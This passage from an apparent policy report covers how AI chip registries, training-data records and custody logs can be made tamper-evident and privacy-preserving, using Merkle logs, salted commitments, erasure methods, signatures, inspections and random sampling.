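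Choi and colleagues had to allow for small differences between the recorded and repeated weights, and someone could hide a little extra data within that tolerance. Exact replay allows a bit-for-bit comparison, which will almost certainly reveal even one extra document in a repeated step. But someone has to repeat that particular step, and Gensyn published its entire dataset and every checkpoint so that people could. A company with trade secrets would have to let auditors repeat steps inside a closed facility.

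Other systems are designed to reduce the work of partial checks. When a customer has paid someone else to adapt a model, *ReplayAudit* (2026) uses measurements recorded during training to choose which intervals to repeat. Exact replay can slow training or force changes to it, so *OVIG* (2026) compares gradients and sets its tolerance from the differences seen in honest runs.

With a zero-knowledge proof, the inspector would not need to see the data. Such a proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so a developer could in principle prove that training on a committed dataset produced these weights. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that training is much harder to prove than a single answer from a model because it runs for a long time, involves randomness and takes far more computation. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes some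 existing certificates as restricted to tiny models.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proofs for much larger models that take 41 to 59 seconds to produce and under half a second to check. It reduces the computation needed by proving one evaluation of the model instead of every training step. The proof therefore certifies the outcome of training, which is useful to a customer, but an inspector cannot use it to determine what else the model learned from. *ZKPROV* (2025) links a model's answers to a dataset that an authority, such as a hospital, has approved. It aims to prove that the model learned from that dataset, which is a more modest goal than proving that it learned from nothing else.

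For an agreement between rivals, exact replay in a shared secure facility still seems the best option, because it needs no new mathematics. The developer would have to accept some loss of speed and design the training run from the beginning so that it can be replayed.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some developers to document their data. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must describe where their training data came from and how they selected, labelled and cleaned it. They must keep this documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. Providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of the content they used for training. This requirement has applied to new models since August 2025.

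High-risk systems must also log events automatically, and providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Ojewale and colleagues cite the logging duty, in Article 12, as a reason to build audit trails. But that duty covers only events that occur while the system operates. It would apply to the bank's chatbot answering customers, if the chatbot counted as high-risk, but not to the filter that prepared its training data, which only the documentation would cover.

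The high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until, at the latest, December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

None of these duties requires hashes, Merkle trees or outside witnesses. A provider can comply with a text document and an ordinary database, and could quietly rewrite both after a complaint. The simplest voluntary improvement would be to hash the data documentation on the day of release and send the hash to a public log.

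## Correcting an entry without erasing it

A developer that commits to its data documentation on release day may find a mistake in it a week later. Chip inventories also contain mistakes, such as when a technician types 4417 instead of 4471 or two colleagues scan the same crate. In an ordinary database someone would edit the record, but an append-only log doesn't allow changes to existing entries.

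The standard remedy is a new entry that names the old one, gives the right value and the reason, and identifies who authorised the change. The old entry stays where it is. Suppose a data centre in Texas installs chip 4471 on 3 March and makes two mistakes in recording it:

```
entry 812    3 March    chip 4417 installed in server 20
                        signed: technician

entry 1140   9 March    corrects: entry 812
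                        new value: chip 4471 installed in server 20
                        reason: digits swapped while typing
                        authorised: inventory manager

entry 1377   20 March   corrects: entry 1140
                        new value: chip 4471 installed in server 21
                        reason: technician misread the server label
                        authorised: inventory manager
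```

An inspector can use this record to see where the chip is and what the registry listed on any earlier day. If she searched for chip 4471 on 5 March and found nothing, she can find the reason in entry 1140. Entry 1377 refers to entry 1140 rather than entry 812, so the corrections form a single chain. If both corrections had referred to entry 812, she could not tell whether the second replaced the first or whether two clerks had each corrected entry 812 without knowing about the other's correction.

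This method works for wrong entries. It does not erase personal data or repair faults in the log itself.

### How a reader finds the latest entry

Entry 1140 is out of date, but it is still in the log, so its inclusion proof will always be valid. Someone who wants to mislead a buyer can show them entry 1140 with its proof and not mention the correction in entry 1377. To rule out a later correction, the buyer would have to read every entry after 1140.

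Datasets have the same problem. Suppose the developer in the previous section learns that it never had a licence for the news archive in entry E2, and adds a correction. Entry E3 still contains the hash of the original E2, so a customer who traces the model back through its parents arrives at the uncorrected entry.

*Verifiable Data Structures* (Eijdenberg, Laurie and Cutter, 2015) describes a verifiable map, a Merkle tree arranged by name instead of by time. The SHA-256 hash of "chip 4471" is a 256-bit number, and the chip's current value goes in the leaf with that number. The tree has 2²⁵⁶ leaves, far too many to store. But nearly all are empty, so the operator can calculate the hash of an empty branch once and reuse it. As with the tree that can prove an article is absent from a dataset, a short proof shows either the chip's value or that the map does not list the chip.

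A map alone is not enough for custody records because each root covers only one moment. The operator could list chip 4471 in Texas on Monday, in Singapore on Tuesday and in Texas again on Wednesday. A reader who saw only Monday's and Wednesday's roots would not notice the change on Tuesday.

Eijdenberg and his co-authors therefore combine the two structures in a log-backed map:

1. Submitters add every installation, transfer and correction to an ordinary Merkle log.
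2. The map's operator applies the entries in order. For entry 1140, it empties the leaf for chip 4417 and fills the one for chip 4471. For entry 1377, it changes server 20 to server 21.
3. The operator signs the map's root together with the size and root of the log it used.
4. It adds each signed map root to a second log, so that readers and auditors can check that they received the same map.
5. A reader who asks about chip 4471 receives "server 21, entry 1377" and a proof under the latest map root.

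The reader's proof does not show that the operator applied the entries correctly. An auditor has to check that by replaying the whole log and comparing the resulting map root with the signed one. A reader could therefore act on a false answer before an auditor catches it.

The map and the log can have different operators, so an inspectorate could build its own map from a chip maker's log. Replaying the log should be practical. If each of 22 million chips had ten entries of 500 bytes, the log would be 110 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop.

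### Doing without the replay

Some researchers have tried to make the replay unnecessary. *Transparency Logs via Append-Only Authenticated Dictionaries* (Tomescu, Bhupatiraju et al., 2019) explains why this is difficult. If a tree is arranged by time, a short proof can show that nobody removed anything, but the operator has to send the whole log to prove that a reader has every entry about one chip. Arranging the tree by name makes lookup proofs short, but proving that nobody removed anything then takes far more data. An operator could keep both trees, but someone would still have to check that they contain the same entries.

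Their append-only authenticated dictionary uses algebra to make both proofs fairly short. It turns each entry into a number and the set of entries into a polynomial. If the entries are 2 and 3, the polynomial is (x − 2)(x − 3). Adding entry 5 gives

(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 5).

The old polynomial divides the new one exactly, and the quotient is x − 5. If the operator had dropped entry 3, the division would leave a remainder. The operator publishes only a disguised value of the polynomial at a secret point, and the proof is the quotient in the same disguised form. The operator can use related arithmetic to show that a lookup returned every entry filed under a chip's number.

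The design is slow and uses a lot of memory, and Tomescu and colleagues say it is not yet practical. Adding an entry took 5.75 seconds on average, or 0.76 seconds per entry when the researchers added 8,192 at once. The lookup test used 263 GiB of memory for about a million entries. The design also requires several parties to create the secret point jointly without any of them learning it, because anyone who knew it could forge proofs. The researchers suggest companies such as Google, Facebook and Apple for this role, but rival governments would probably insist on taking part themselves.

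*Merkle2*, by Hu, Hooshmand and colleagues, uses only hashes and signatures. Its outer tree orders entries by time, and each node in that tree has a smaller tree that orders the entries below it by name. A log of 14 entries, numbered 0 to 13, consists of blocks of eight, four and two. If the latest entry about a chip is number 9, the operator shows what the block from 8 to 11 contains about that chip and proves that the block from 12 to 13 contains nothing about it. The reader checks a few blocks instead of every later entry.

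These are the proof sizes for logs of about a million entries:

| Design | Proof of a chip's latest value | Proof that nobody removed anything |
|---|---|---|
| Log arranged by time | Every later entry | Under 1 KB |
| Map arranged by name | About 640 bytes, but only for that root | 32 MiB |
| Log-backed map | About 640 bytes, plus a proof that the map's root is in the second log | Under 1 KB for the log; a full replay for the map |
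| Append-only authenticated dictionary | 95 KiB for a name with 32 values | 3.5 KiB |
| Merkle² | 9.8 KB | About 650 bytes |

Merkle² needs about 22 GiB of memory at this size, a twelfth of what the dictionary used. Its greatest advantage is in monitoring. In CONIKS, an earlier system for publishing people's encryption keys, each person has to check their own key under every new root, which means downloading about 5.4 GB a month if there is a new root every second. In Merkle² the check takes 22.9 KB, however many roots the operator has published.

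A chip registry would gain little from this, because hourly roots would be frequent enough. At that rate, a CONIKS user would download only about 1.5 MB a month, and Hu and colleagues found that a CONIKS server could support twice as many users as a server running their own system.

The larger problem is that both systems rely on the owner of a record to check it. Someone whose encryption key is listed wrongly wants the mistake fixed, but a company that has sold a chip to a smuggler wants the false entry left alone, so inspectors would have to check the records themselves. Since they would need to read the whole log anyway, a log-backed map seems the best choice for a chip registry.

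### Rules in nuclear, drug and securities records

Governments have long required corrections that leave the original entry in place. *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)* is the model for agreements under which states report nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It defines a correction as an entry that fixes a mistake or reflects a better measurement, and requires each correction to identify the entry it concerns. An entry that records missing material, or a difference between the shipper's and the receiver's figures, is called an adjustment. A chip registry should make the same distinction, so that a company that cannot find a chip has to report it missing and cannot record the loss as a correction.

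The IAEA's *Report Forms and Explanations for Their Use* (2001) tells states to number their reports without gaps and to number every line, so that they can identify old entries exactly. A correction cites the old report and line, then repeats the whole line with the wrong data changed. According to the IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook*, corrections go in a later report of the same type, a note can explain the reason, and the agency keeps an audit trail of every change.

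Britain's *Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit) Regulations 2019* require the operator of a nuclear site to delete a wrong line by citing its report number, line number and hash code, and then to add the right version. If the operator forgot a line, they add it with its own label and a reference to the report in which it belonged. Every correction in a chain carries the date of the first line, so an inspector can see how far back the chain goes.

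The hash code is for quality control. It is labeled CRC, which normally means a checksum that catches accidental errors but is easy for a forger to match. A custody log would use SHA-256 instead, to tie each correction to the exact text it replaces.

The US Food and Drug Administration has had a similar rule for electronic records since 1997. The rule, *Controls for closed systems* in the eCFR, requires computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails of every action that creates, modifies or deletes a record. Changes "shall not obscure previously recorded information", and companies must keep the trail at least as long as the record. A separate rule for laboratory studies also requires the reason for each change, according to FDAnews' *Audit Trails Remain Critical Defense During FDA Inspection*. Buta, writing on the blog of ISPE, a professional society for pharmaceutical engineers, considers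 the 1997 clause one of the most under-implemented. Many companies log who changed what and when, and assume that is enough.

US securities brokers that kept electronic records once had to store them in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase. The SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023) explains that brokers may now use an audit trail instead. The trail must include every modification and deletion, when each was made, who made it where applicable, and whatever is needed to recreate the original record.

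The audit-trail rule applies only to final records, not drafts, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022). Exempting drafts is reasonable for a broker's letters, but a chip registry should not do the same, because a company could call an awkward entry a draft until the inspectors had left.

Neither the drug rule nor the securities rule requires the company to give an outsider a hash of its audit trail, so its own administrator may still be able to edit the trail. Brokers previously had to engage a third party that could download their records for regulators, but the securities amendments let them appoint one of their own executives instead.

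### When corrections hide a shortage

A company can follow all these rules and still use corrections to cheat. The reseller in the earlier example should have held 10,000 chips, but inspectors found only 6,500. Suppose that it learns of the inspection a week ahead and files these corrections:

| Claimed mistake | Chips | Chips the reseller should hold |
|---|---|---|
| Before any correction | | 10,000 |
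| Staff scanned some chips twice on arrival | 1,200 | 8,800 |
| Staff forgot to record a shipment in May | 1,500 | 7,300 |
| Staff forgot to record chips that burned out in June | 800 | 6,500 |

The inspectors count 6,500 chips, and the records no longer show a shortage. Every correction identifies an old or missing entry, includes a reason and is signed.

With a witnessed log, the inspectors can see when each correction was made and which key signed it. They can calculate a shortage of 3,500 from a checkpoint saved before they announced the visit, then ask for evidence for each correction made since. They cannot determine from the log whether 800 chips really burned out.

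Deadlines make late changes easy to spot. The IAEA's model agreement gives states 30 days after the end of the month to report changes in their inventories. The European Union's 2025 regulation on nuclear safeguards normally gives operators 15 days, and three weeks to explain a report if the European Commission asks. But states can use the IAEA's forms to correct inventory lists and balance reports at any time, which makes sense because a strict cut-off would leave known mistakes in the record. A chip registry could accept late corrections but label them as late and require evidence before they reduce the number of chips a company has to account for.

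A second signature helps most when it comes from another company. An inventory manager who signs beside a technician may catch typing errors, but both work for the reseller. The registry should require the same outside signatures for a late entry as for one made on time, so the customer should sign for the May shipment and the independent observer for the burned-out chips. The claim about double scanning is the easiest to check, because a chip scanned twice appears twice under the same ID, so the claim is false if the original sale lists 40,000 different IDs.

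The registry could also publish how many corrections each company makes per thousand entries, and how many of them raise or lower the number of chips the company has to account for. Corrections of honest mistakes should include some of each. If both were equally likely, 20 independent corrections would all lower the number only about once in a million times. Real mistakes are often related, for example when one faulty scanner miscounts a whole delivery, so a one-sided pattern is a reason to investigate and not proof of fraud.

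Published rates could also discourage companies from looking for mistakes. Regulators should therefore expect some corrections from everyone, and consider inspecting a large company that never files any.

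## Keeping trade secrets and personal data out of a permanent record

Correcting an entry leaves the original in the log, so a trade secret or a person's name logged by mistake stays there. Logging a hash instead of the entry is the obvious precaution, but a bare hash hides very little if outsiders can guess what the entry says.

### Guessing a chip ID from its hash

The lot, wafer number and position that make up a chip ID each have few possible values. Suppose a factory has made a million lots, with 25 wafers in each lot and 70 dies on each wafer:

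1,000,000 × 25 × 70 = 1.75 billion possible IDs.

Tom's Hardware's *Tests show $30,000 AI GPUs are terrible password crackers* reports SHA-256 speeds for several graphics processors. An Nvidia H200 computed 15.1 billion hashes per second, and the RTX 5090, a gaming card, computed 27.7 billion. At those speeds, the H200 could hash every possible ID in about 0.12 seconds and the RTX 5090 in about 0.06. Anyone who kept the results could look up the ID behind every bare hash in the registry.

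Adding the buyer and the date to the entry adds little protection. 200 possible buyers and 365 possible dates bring the total to about 128 trillion combinations, which the gaming card could try in about 77 minutes at the same speed. Inclusion proofs also reveal the hashes of neighbouring entries. The buyer who received h(5) in the proof for record 4 could use it to work out who bought the chips in record 5.

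### Opening one entry and not its neighbours

To prevent guessing, the submitter hashes each entry together with a salt:

c = H(salt || entry).

An attacker now has to guess the salt as well. Even with a salt of only 16 random bytes, a million RTX 5090s would need about 390 trillion years to try every value.

Each entry needs its own salt. If a company reused one salt, opening a single entry to a customer would reveal it, and the customer could then guess the other entries. The salt must also have a fixed length. Otherwise a dishonest seller could log a sale of "164 chips" and later claim that the 1 was the last character of the salt and the entry read "64 chips", since both readings give the same hash.

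Suppose an inspector asks to see record 4 in a log of eight. The company hands over the record, its salt and the usual inclusion proof, and the inspector computes:

```
c(4) = H(salt 4 || record 4)
h(4) = H(0x00 || c(4))
```

From there the inspector continues up the tree to the root as before. The proof still contains h(5), but the inspector can't guess record 5 without its salt. The inspector should choose which records to open, because the company would avoid the embarrassing ones.

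A company can also open part of an entry. An inspector who wants to know where a chip is doesn't need to know its price, so the company can salt and hash each field separately and log the list of hashes:

```
chip:      H(salt a || chip ID)
location:  H(salt b || data centre)
buyer:     H(salt c || company name)
price:     H(salt d || amount)
```

It then reveals the first two values with their salts, and only the hashes of the other two. *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens*, by Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, sets out an internet standard for doing this with signed data. The standard also allows decoy hashes, which hide how many fields an entry has.

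### What outsiders can still learn

Salts hide the contents of entries, but outsiders can still see how fast the log grows. If a chip maker's log gains 900 entries in a normal week and 3,000 in the last week of March, a competitor can guess that sales rose sharply at the end of the quarter. Each way of hiding this growth also makes the log less useful to the verifier.

| What leaks | Remedy | What it costs the verifier |
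|---|---|---|
| Number of entries | Log exactly 1,000 entries a day, using salted dummies to make up the number | Inspectors have to open the dummies to check that none is a real sale |
| Timing | Publish a root at the same time every day, even if nothing happened | The operator can change new entries unnoticed until the next root |
| Batch size | Give each batch its own tree and publish only the root | Outsiders cannot count the entries or look through them |
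| Submitter | Put the submitter's signature inside the salted entry | Outsiders cannot tell who is responsible for an entry |

Padding the log with dummy entries hinders verification least, because opening a dummy reveals only that it is a dummy, so the inspector can ask to see all of them. The company has to set the daily number of entries high enough for its busiest day, or some sales will reach the log late.

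Fixed publishing times have a bigger drawback because they give owners time to backdate entries. If a chip stops responding to location checks at 9 a.m. and the log publishes its root at midnight, the owner has 15 hours to add a transfer with an earlier date. With weekly publication, the owner could have nearly a week.

nacicankaya's proposal for TSMC relies on batches of undisclosed size. The size can still leak through inclusion proofs, since a proof with 11 hashes usually means that the batch has between 1,025 and 2,048 entries. Padding every batch to the same size would prevent this. TSMC should also commit to the number of real IDs, so that it cannot later dispute how many there were. The log format by Sparysh and Verteletskyi records the number of entries under each root, and anyone who receives the entries should reject a set with a different number. TSMC could salt and hash the number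 and reveal it only to inspectors.

If the log hides who submitted an entry, an inspector who wants to open it may not know whom to ask. The operator could keep a sealed list of submitters, but the operator would then know who submitted what.

### Records that are all the same size

The length of a record can also give something away. In a medical log, for example, a long record may mean a scan or a detailed clinical note. Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, proposes replacing each record with a signed item of fixed size. The design, first released in November 2025, works like this:

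1. The system describes an event E in k separate fields, such as the input, the output and the model version.
2. It hashes each field: fᵢ = H(φᵢ(E)), where φᵢ is the rule for writing out field i.
3. It signs the list of hashes.
4. It links the items in a hash chain or puts them in a Merkle tree.

Kao found that 8 to 12 fields were often enough for clinical and pharmaceutical work. An item with twelve 32-byte hashes and a 64-byte signature takes 448 bytes, whether it describes a one-word answer or a scan.

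Kao gives proofs of three properties, assuming that nobody can find hash collisions or forge signatures:

- The same item cannot be valid evidence for two different events.
- Nobody without the signing key can produce valid evidence for an event that the system never signed.
- Two different sequences of items cannot end in the same chain value.

Kao calls the last property "non-equivocation", but it doesn't prevent a split view, in which the two chains end differently. The proof also has a gap when the two sequences differ in length, because it then needs the assumption that nobody can find an input that hashes to all zeros, the chain's starting value. Signing the number of items along with the end of the chain would close this gap.

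In tests with artificial events, the prototype produced about 35,000 items per second on a single thread and 280,000 on 16 cores. A mid-range graphics processor checked 400,000 per second. Kao estimates that a million items need a few gigabytes of storage, including signatures and some metadata.

The hash's fixed size hides a record's length, but the design doesn't specify a salt, so outsiders can still guess the content. If a field records whether a patient received treatment A or B, an outsider can find the answer by hashing both options and comparing the results. Kao lets the system's builders decide how to write out the fields, and they should add a salt to each one.

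### Proving a total without showing the entries

Sometimes a verifier needs only a sum. A reseller may refuse to show a foreign government its shipments, but be willing to prove how many chips it should hold. Zero-knowledge techniques make this possible. A simple version uses commitments that anyone can add up without opening them:

C = gᵛ hʳ.

Here v is the number of chips and r is a random value that works like a salt. The numbers g and h are public, and belong to a kind of arithmetic in which computing a power is easy but working back to the exponent is infeasible. If the reseller receives 40,000 chips and ships 30,000, multiplying the two commitments gives

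g⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ hʳ¹ × g⁻³⁰⁰⁰⁰ hʳ² = g¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ hʳ¹⁺ʳ².

The reseller announces that the total is 10,000 and reveals the sum of r1 and r2. The government multiplies the logged commitments and checks that the result matches the announced values. It learns the total but not the size of either shipment.

The reseller could cheat by recording a delivery of minus 3,500 chips, which would lower the total by the number it had sold to a smuggler. It must therefore attach a range proof to each commitment, showing that the hidden number lies between, say, zero and a million. The parties also have to choose h so that nobody knows which power of g it is, because anyone who knew that power could open a commitment to any number.

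This is practical now. The cryptocurrency Monero has hidden payment amounts with such commitments since 2017, and its range proofs take up less than a kilobyte. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance has used more general zero-knowledge proofs since 2023 to show that its customers' balances add up to a stated total and that none is negative. The operator of a chip registry would also want to prove that no chip appears twice, and could do so by sorting the hidden IDs and proving that each is larger than the last. That takes more computing power, but far less than proving how a developer trained a large model.

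A zero-knowledge proof of a total covers only what the reseller logged, so someone still has to count the chips. Opening the entries is simpler for an inspector with clearance, and it also provides the chip IDs to look for. Zero-knowledge totals seem worth the trouble mainly between governments that refuse to show each other any entries.

### The right to have data erased

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can have false data about them corrected and, in many cases, have their data erased. An organisation normally has one month to act on a request, or up to three if the case is complex. The GDPR protects people, not companies, so most of a chip registry falls outside it. But the registry may name the technicians who signed entries, and logs of training data or AI workloads may cover personal documents and customers' messages.

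The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, issued draft guidance on blockchains in 2025 and published the final version, *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies*, in July 2026. Very little changed between the two, according to Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*. Parts of the guidelines do not apply to a blockchain that a single organisation runs for itself, and a Merkle log with one operator may not count as a blockchain. The GDPR still applies to personal data in such a log.

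The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) says organisations cannot excuse non-compliance with the GDPR by arguing that a record is technically impossible to change. It says they should plan for erasure before putting personal data on a blockchain, because otherwise they may have to delete the whole chain. Some respondents to the public consultation argued that a blockchain's permanence overrides the GDPR, which the EDPB dismissed as a misinterpretation. It also declined to recognise any particular cryptographic method as fully compliant.

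Correcting false data is easier. The EDPB accepts that a later entry can sometimes cancel an earlier one that stays on the chain, as with corrections to a chip registry. In other cases, the organisation has to erase the false data.

There are three main ways to erase something from an append-only log.

| Method | What the log still proves | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the data outside the log and delete it with its salt | An entry existed at this position by this date | Someone may have kept a copy of the data and salt |
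| Encrypt the data and destroy the key | The same, and the length of the encrypted data | Someone may have kept the key, or may break the encryption later |
| Let key holders rewrite the entry | The current version has the key holders' approval | They may rewrite entries for other reasons |

### Deleting the data and its salt

Suppose the technician who typed 4417 instead of 4471 leaves the company and asks it to erase their name from entry 812. If the name has its own salt, the data centre can delete the name and the salt, and still open the chip ID, server and date. Every other proof in the log keeps working. It has to delete the salt too, because someone who had it could identify the technician by trying the names of all 50 who worked there. The data centre could avoid most such requests by logging staff numbers and keeping the list of names elsewhere.

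The EDPB regards a salted hash as personal data, but says that it should no longer be linkable to the original once the salt is deleted, provided nobody leaks the salt or breaks the hash function. One passage in the guidelines recommends keyed hashes, among other methods, for organisations that have to put personal data on a chain, but a later passage advises against recording hashed personal data there. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which it opened for public comment, may settle whether a hash left after the salt is deleted counts as anonymous.

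The EDPB is more confident about "perfectly hiding" commitments, which nobody can link to the data once it is deleted, however much computing power they have. The commitment gᵛhʳ is perfectly hiding because every possible v has some r that fits, whereas a salted SHA-256 hash hides the data only in practice. However, a large quantum computer could let a dishonest submitter open gᵛhʳ to a false value, and no commitment can both hide data perfectly and bind its author perfectly. A salted hash seems the better choice for a custody log that may serve as evidence decades from now.

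Deleting data can also destroy evidence about other things. If a developer erases one document from a training set, nobody can exactly repeat the training steps that used it. In the cluster design that hashes 150 packets at a time, erasing one customer's answer makes it impossible to check the other answers hashed with it. An agreement on AI would therefore have to specify how long operators keep such data, and EU law would have to allow it. One precedent is the EU's money laundering rules, which require firms to keep identification and transaction data for at least five years after a customer leaves.

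A reseller might also invent an erasure request to delete the record of a diverted shipment. The registry should allow only fields about people to be deleted, and should log each deletion with a reason and a second signature.

### Destroying the key

In Sparysh and Verteletskyi's format, the hash chain covers the encrypted text of each record, and the keys are kept outside the log. To erase a record, the operator destroys its key and adds an entry saying so. The encrypted text stays in place, so the chain still verifies, and an auditor reports the record as unreadable rather than missing.

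Destroying an encryption key makes every copy of the log entries it encrypts unreadable at once, including copies in forgotten backups. But the operator has to decide in advance how much each key covers. If it uses one key per day, erasing one person's data means erasing everything from that day.

The encrypted text also remains available to anyone who might break it later. The EDPB warns that even perfectly implemented encryption will eventually become obsolete if the chain exists indefinitely. Deleting the data and its salt is safer because it leaves no encrypted copy to attack.

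Encryption can also weaken the log as evidence, even if no one erases anything. The format uses AES-GCM, a standard cipher that lets a dishonest submitter prepare one encrypted text that decrypts to two different messages under two different keys. The submitter could log that text and decide later which key to hand over. Logging a hash of the key with the encrypted text would prevent this.

### Letting key holders rewrite entries

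A redactable ledger uses a chameleon hash, a function with a secret key that lets its holder replace an entry without changing the hash. One version uses the same formula as the commitments above, gᵐhʳ, where m is the entry and r is a random value, but here the key holder knows which power of g equals h. If h = g³, the hash is g to the power of m + 3r. An entry of 5 with r = 2 gives 5 + 3 × 2 = 11, and an entry of 8 with r = 1 gives 8 + 3 × 1 = 11. The key holder can therefore replace 5 with 8 without changing the rest of the ledger.

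The replaced data really is gone from the ledger, which is an advantage over the other two methods. But the regulator's saved root still matches after the change, and so do the inclusion and consistency proofs, which were supposed to reveal exactly this kind of rewriting. A regulator who kept the old entry could show that somebody with the key had replaced it, but not which version came first. (In this simple version, anyone with both entries can also calculate the key, (8 − 5) / (2 − 1) = 3, so practical designs are more complicated.)

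Splitting the key among ten parties and requiring any seven to act together to use it would make abuse harder. On the permissioned ledger described earlier, members who opposed a rewrite could still produce the old version with its signatures. But with a chameleon hash, the signatures cover only the hash, so they are also valid for the new version.

Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) tested a more open way to rewrite a ledger in *Blockchain and the right to erasure* (2024). It ran Ethereum's software on a network with approved validators and located every record of one user's account, including traces in smart contracts and transaction receipts. It then distributed new software containing the overwritten records. Validators marked their blocks to show they had installed it, and once enough recent blocks carried the mark, each computer updated its copy of the ledger.

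The blocks record that the network accepted the change, so the rewriting isn't secret. But outsiders still have to trust that the validators changed only what the erasure request required, because the original data is gone. In a chip registry, the same majority of validators could agree to remove the record of a shipment.

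## Whether the entries are true and complete

A reseller can hide a shipment by entering a false record from the start or by entering nothing, so it rarely needs to rewrite the ledger.

Suppose an exporter sells 64 accelerators to a smuggler on 3 March. That afternoon it forges an invoice for ordinary computer parts going to a customer in Malaysia, and logs the invoice's hash. Witnesses sign the checkpoint that evening. Ten years later, every proof is valid and the invoice still matches its hash, even though it was forged.

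If a government builds a data centre in an old mine and never declares it, the log will have no entry for the site and no visible gap where one should be, so a monitor who reads every record will find nothing wrong.

*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) borrows two terms from arms control for these problems. Correctness means that the known chips are doing what their owner declared, and completeness means that the declarations cover every chip that could train a model. A tree of hashes can't prove either, so the evidence has to come from people, machines and records outside the log.

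### Two signatures on one event

When the giver and receiver both sign a chip transfer, their signatures are good evidence of how many chips were handed over. They are poor evidence of where the chips are going, because a dishonest seller and a smuggler both want the entry to show the same false destination, such as Malaysia.

In the Super Micro smuggling case of March 2026, prosecutors allege that insiders and a customer wrote false records together. If so, a rule requiring both sides to sign would not have stopped them. A contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, has since pleaded guilty to four counts, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that the company's co-founder, Wally Liaw, denies the charges.

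The registry therefore needs a signature from someone who would lose by confirming a false destination. A carrier knows where it took the crate and could lose other customers by lying about it. A verifier who relies on such an entry must trust that at least one signer was honest about the fact it records, and that the signers do not secretly share an owner.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes holding the last company in the chain of custody responsible for a diverted chip, but this would do little to deter a shell company that plans to disappear.

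### Readings signed by machines

A chip can sign its reply to a location check, and a power meter can sign its readings. This removes the risk that a clerk types a false number, but the verifier now has to trust everyone who made the device.

*ZTEE*, by Flashbots, a research organisation known for its work on Ethereum, examines who could cheat at each stage of a chip's supply chain. The designer could add a hidden circuit that leaks the signing key, and the factory could alter the design. If another company generates the key and writes it into the chip, that company can keep a copy. Up to ten parties may handle the chip during packaging and testing. The service that vouches for the chip's key could also issue a false certificate.

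Generating the key inside the chip avoids giving a company the chance to copy it. But the chip could still contain hidden circuits, and finding them requires examining it under a microscope and comparing it with a trustworthy blueprint, which manufacturers usually keep secret. Flashbots notes that this becomes harder as circuits shrink, so the most advanced AI chips are probably among the hardest to check.

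Existing security hardware has a discouraging record. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), cites Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel and AMD technologies for protecting computations and verifying hardware. The paper suggests that rivals could instead use simple external sensors, built to a design both sides have vetted, and take apart a random sample of them.

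A signature also covers only the reading. If someone runs a second cable around a power meter, the meter will sign a figure that is too low. The verifier therefore has to trust whoever installed the meter and guards the wiring.

### Inspectors who compare the chip with the entry

An inspector can examine the object itself, but she must be able to recognize a fake. Fortune (2026) reported that the Super Micro case allegedly involved thousands of dummy servers. IAPS reports that one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. It recommends that inspectors check visitors' and guides' credentials against a list supplied beforehand, look for tampered labels, and test whether the equipment works.

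Inspectors cannot use Commerce's export filings as a checklist in place of a registry, because the filings give totals for past shipments and do not show what a site should contain today. IAPS notes that the general record-keeping rules do not require companies to keep inventory logs.

IAPS also proposes random return requests, in which a company must return particular chips at short notice. It rates the idea as highly effective, though nobody yet uses it to enforce export controls. A laboratory could examine a returned chip more thoroughly than an inspector can in a data centre.

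With inspections, the verifier has to trust the inspectors. A bribed inspector can report 500 chips in an empty room. Two inspectors from rival states would be harder to bribe. Both could sign their findings into the log before leaving the site, so neither government could soften the report afterwards.

### How many chips to check

Inspectors cannot test every chip, so they need to know how much a random sample can tell them. Suppose a fraction f of the listed chips is missing. A chip picked at random is in place with probability 1 − f. If the inspector makes k independent picks, the probability that every chip is in place is (1 − f)ᵏ. The probability that she finds at least one missing is therefore

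P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

If 1% of the chips are missing and she checks 300, she has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.049.

| Share of listed chips missing | Chance of detection with 100 checks | Chance with 300 checks | Checks needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 63% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 2,995 |

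The size of the list hardly matters, so 300 checks work about as well for a million chips as for 30,000. On a short list they work slightly better, because the inspector never picks the same chip twice. If 10 chips out of 1,000 are missing, 300 different picks have about a 97% chance of including at least one of them.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation* argues that random audits would probably be enough, because training a leading model takes so many chips. Whether they are enough depends on how inspectors draw the sample. In a national registry of 3 million chips, a secret cluster of 3,000 is 0.1% of the total, and 300 random checks would probably miss it. If all 3,000 came from one company with 30,000 chips, 29 random checks at that company would have a 95% chance of finding that chips were missing. Inspectors should therefore draw a separate sample for each large holder.

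The formula also assumes that the inspector recognises a missing chip. If 1% of the chips have been replaced by dummies and she spots only one dummy in ten, the effective f is 0.1%, and her chance of spotting at least one with 300 checks falls from 95% to 26%. Having each chip sign a random number is slower than reading its label, but seems well worth the time.

### Who picks the sample

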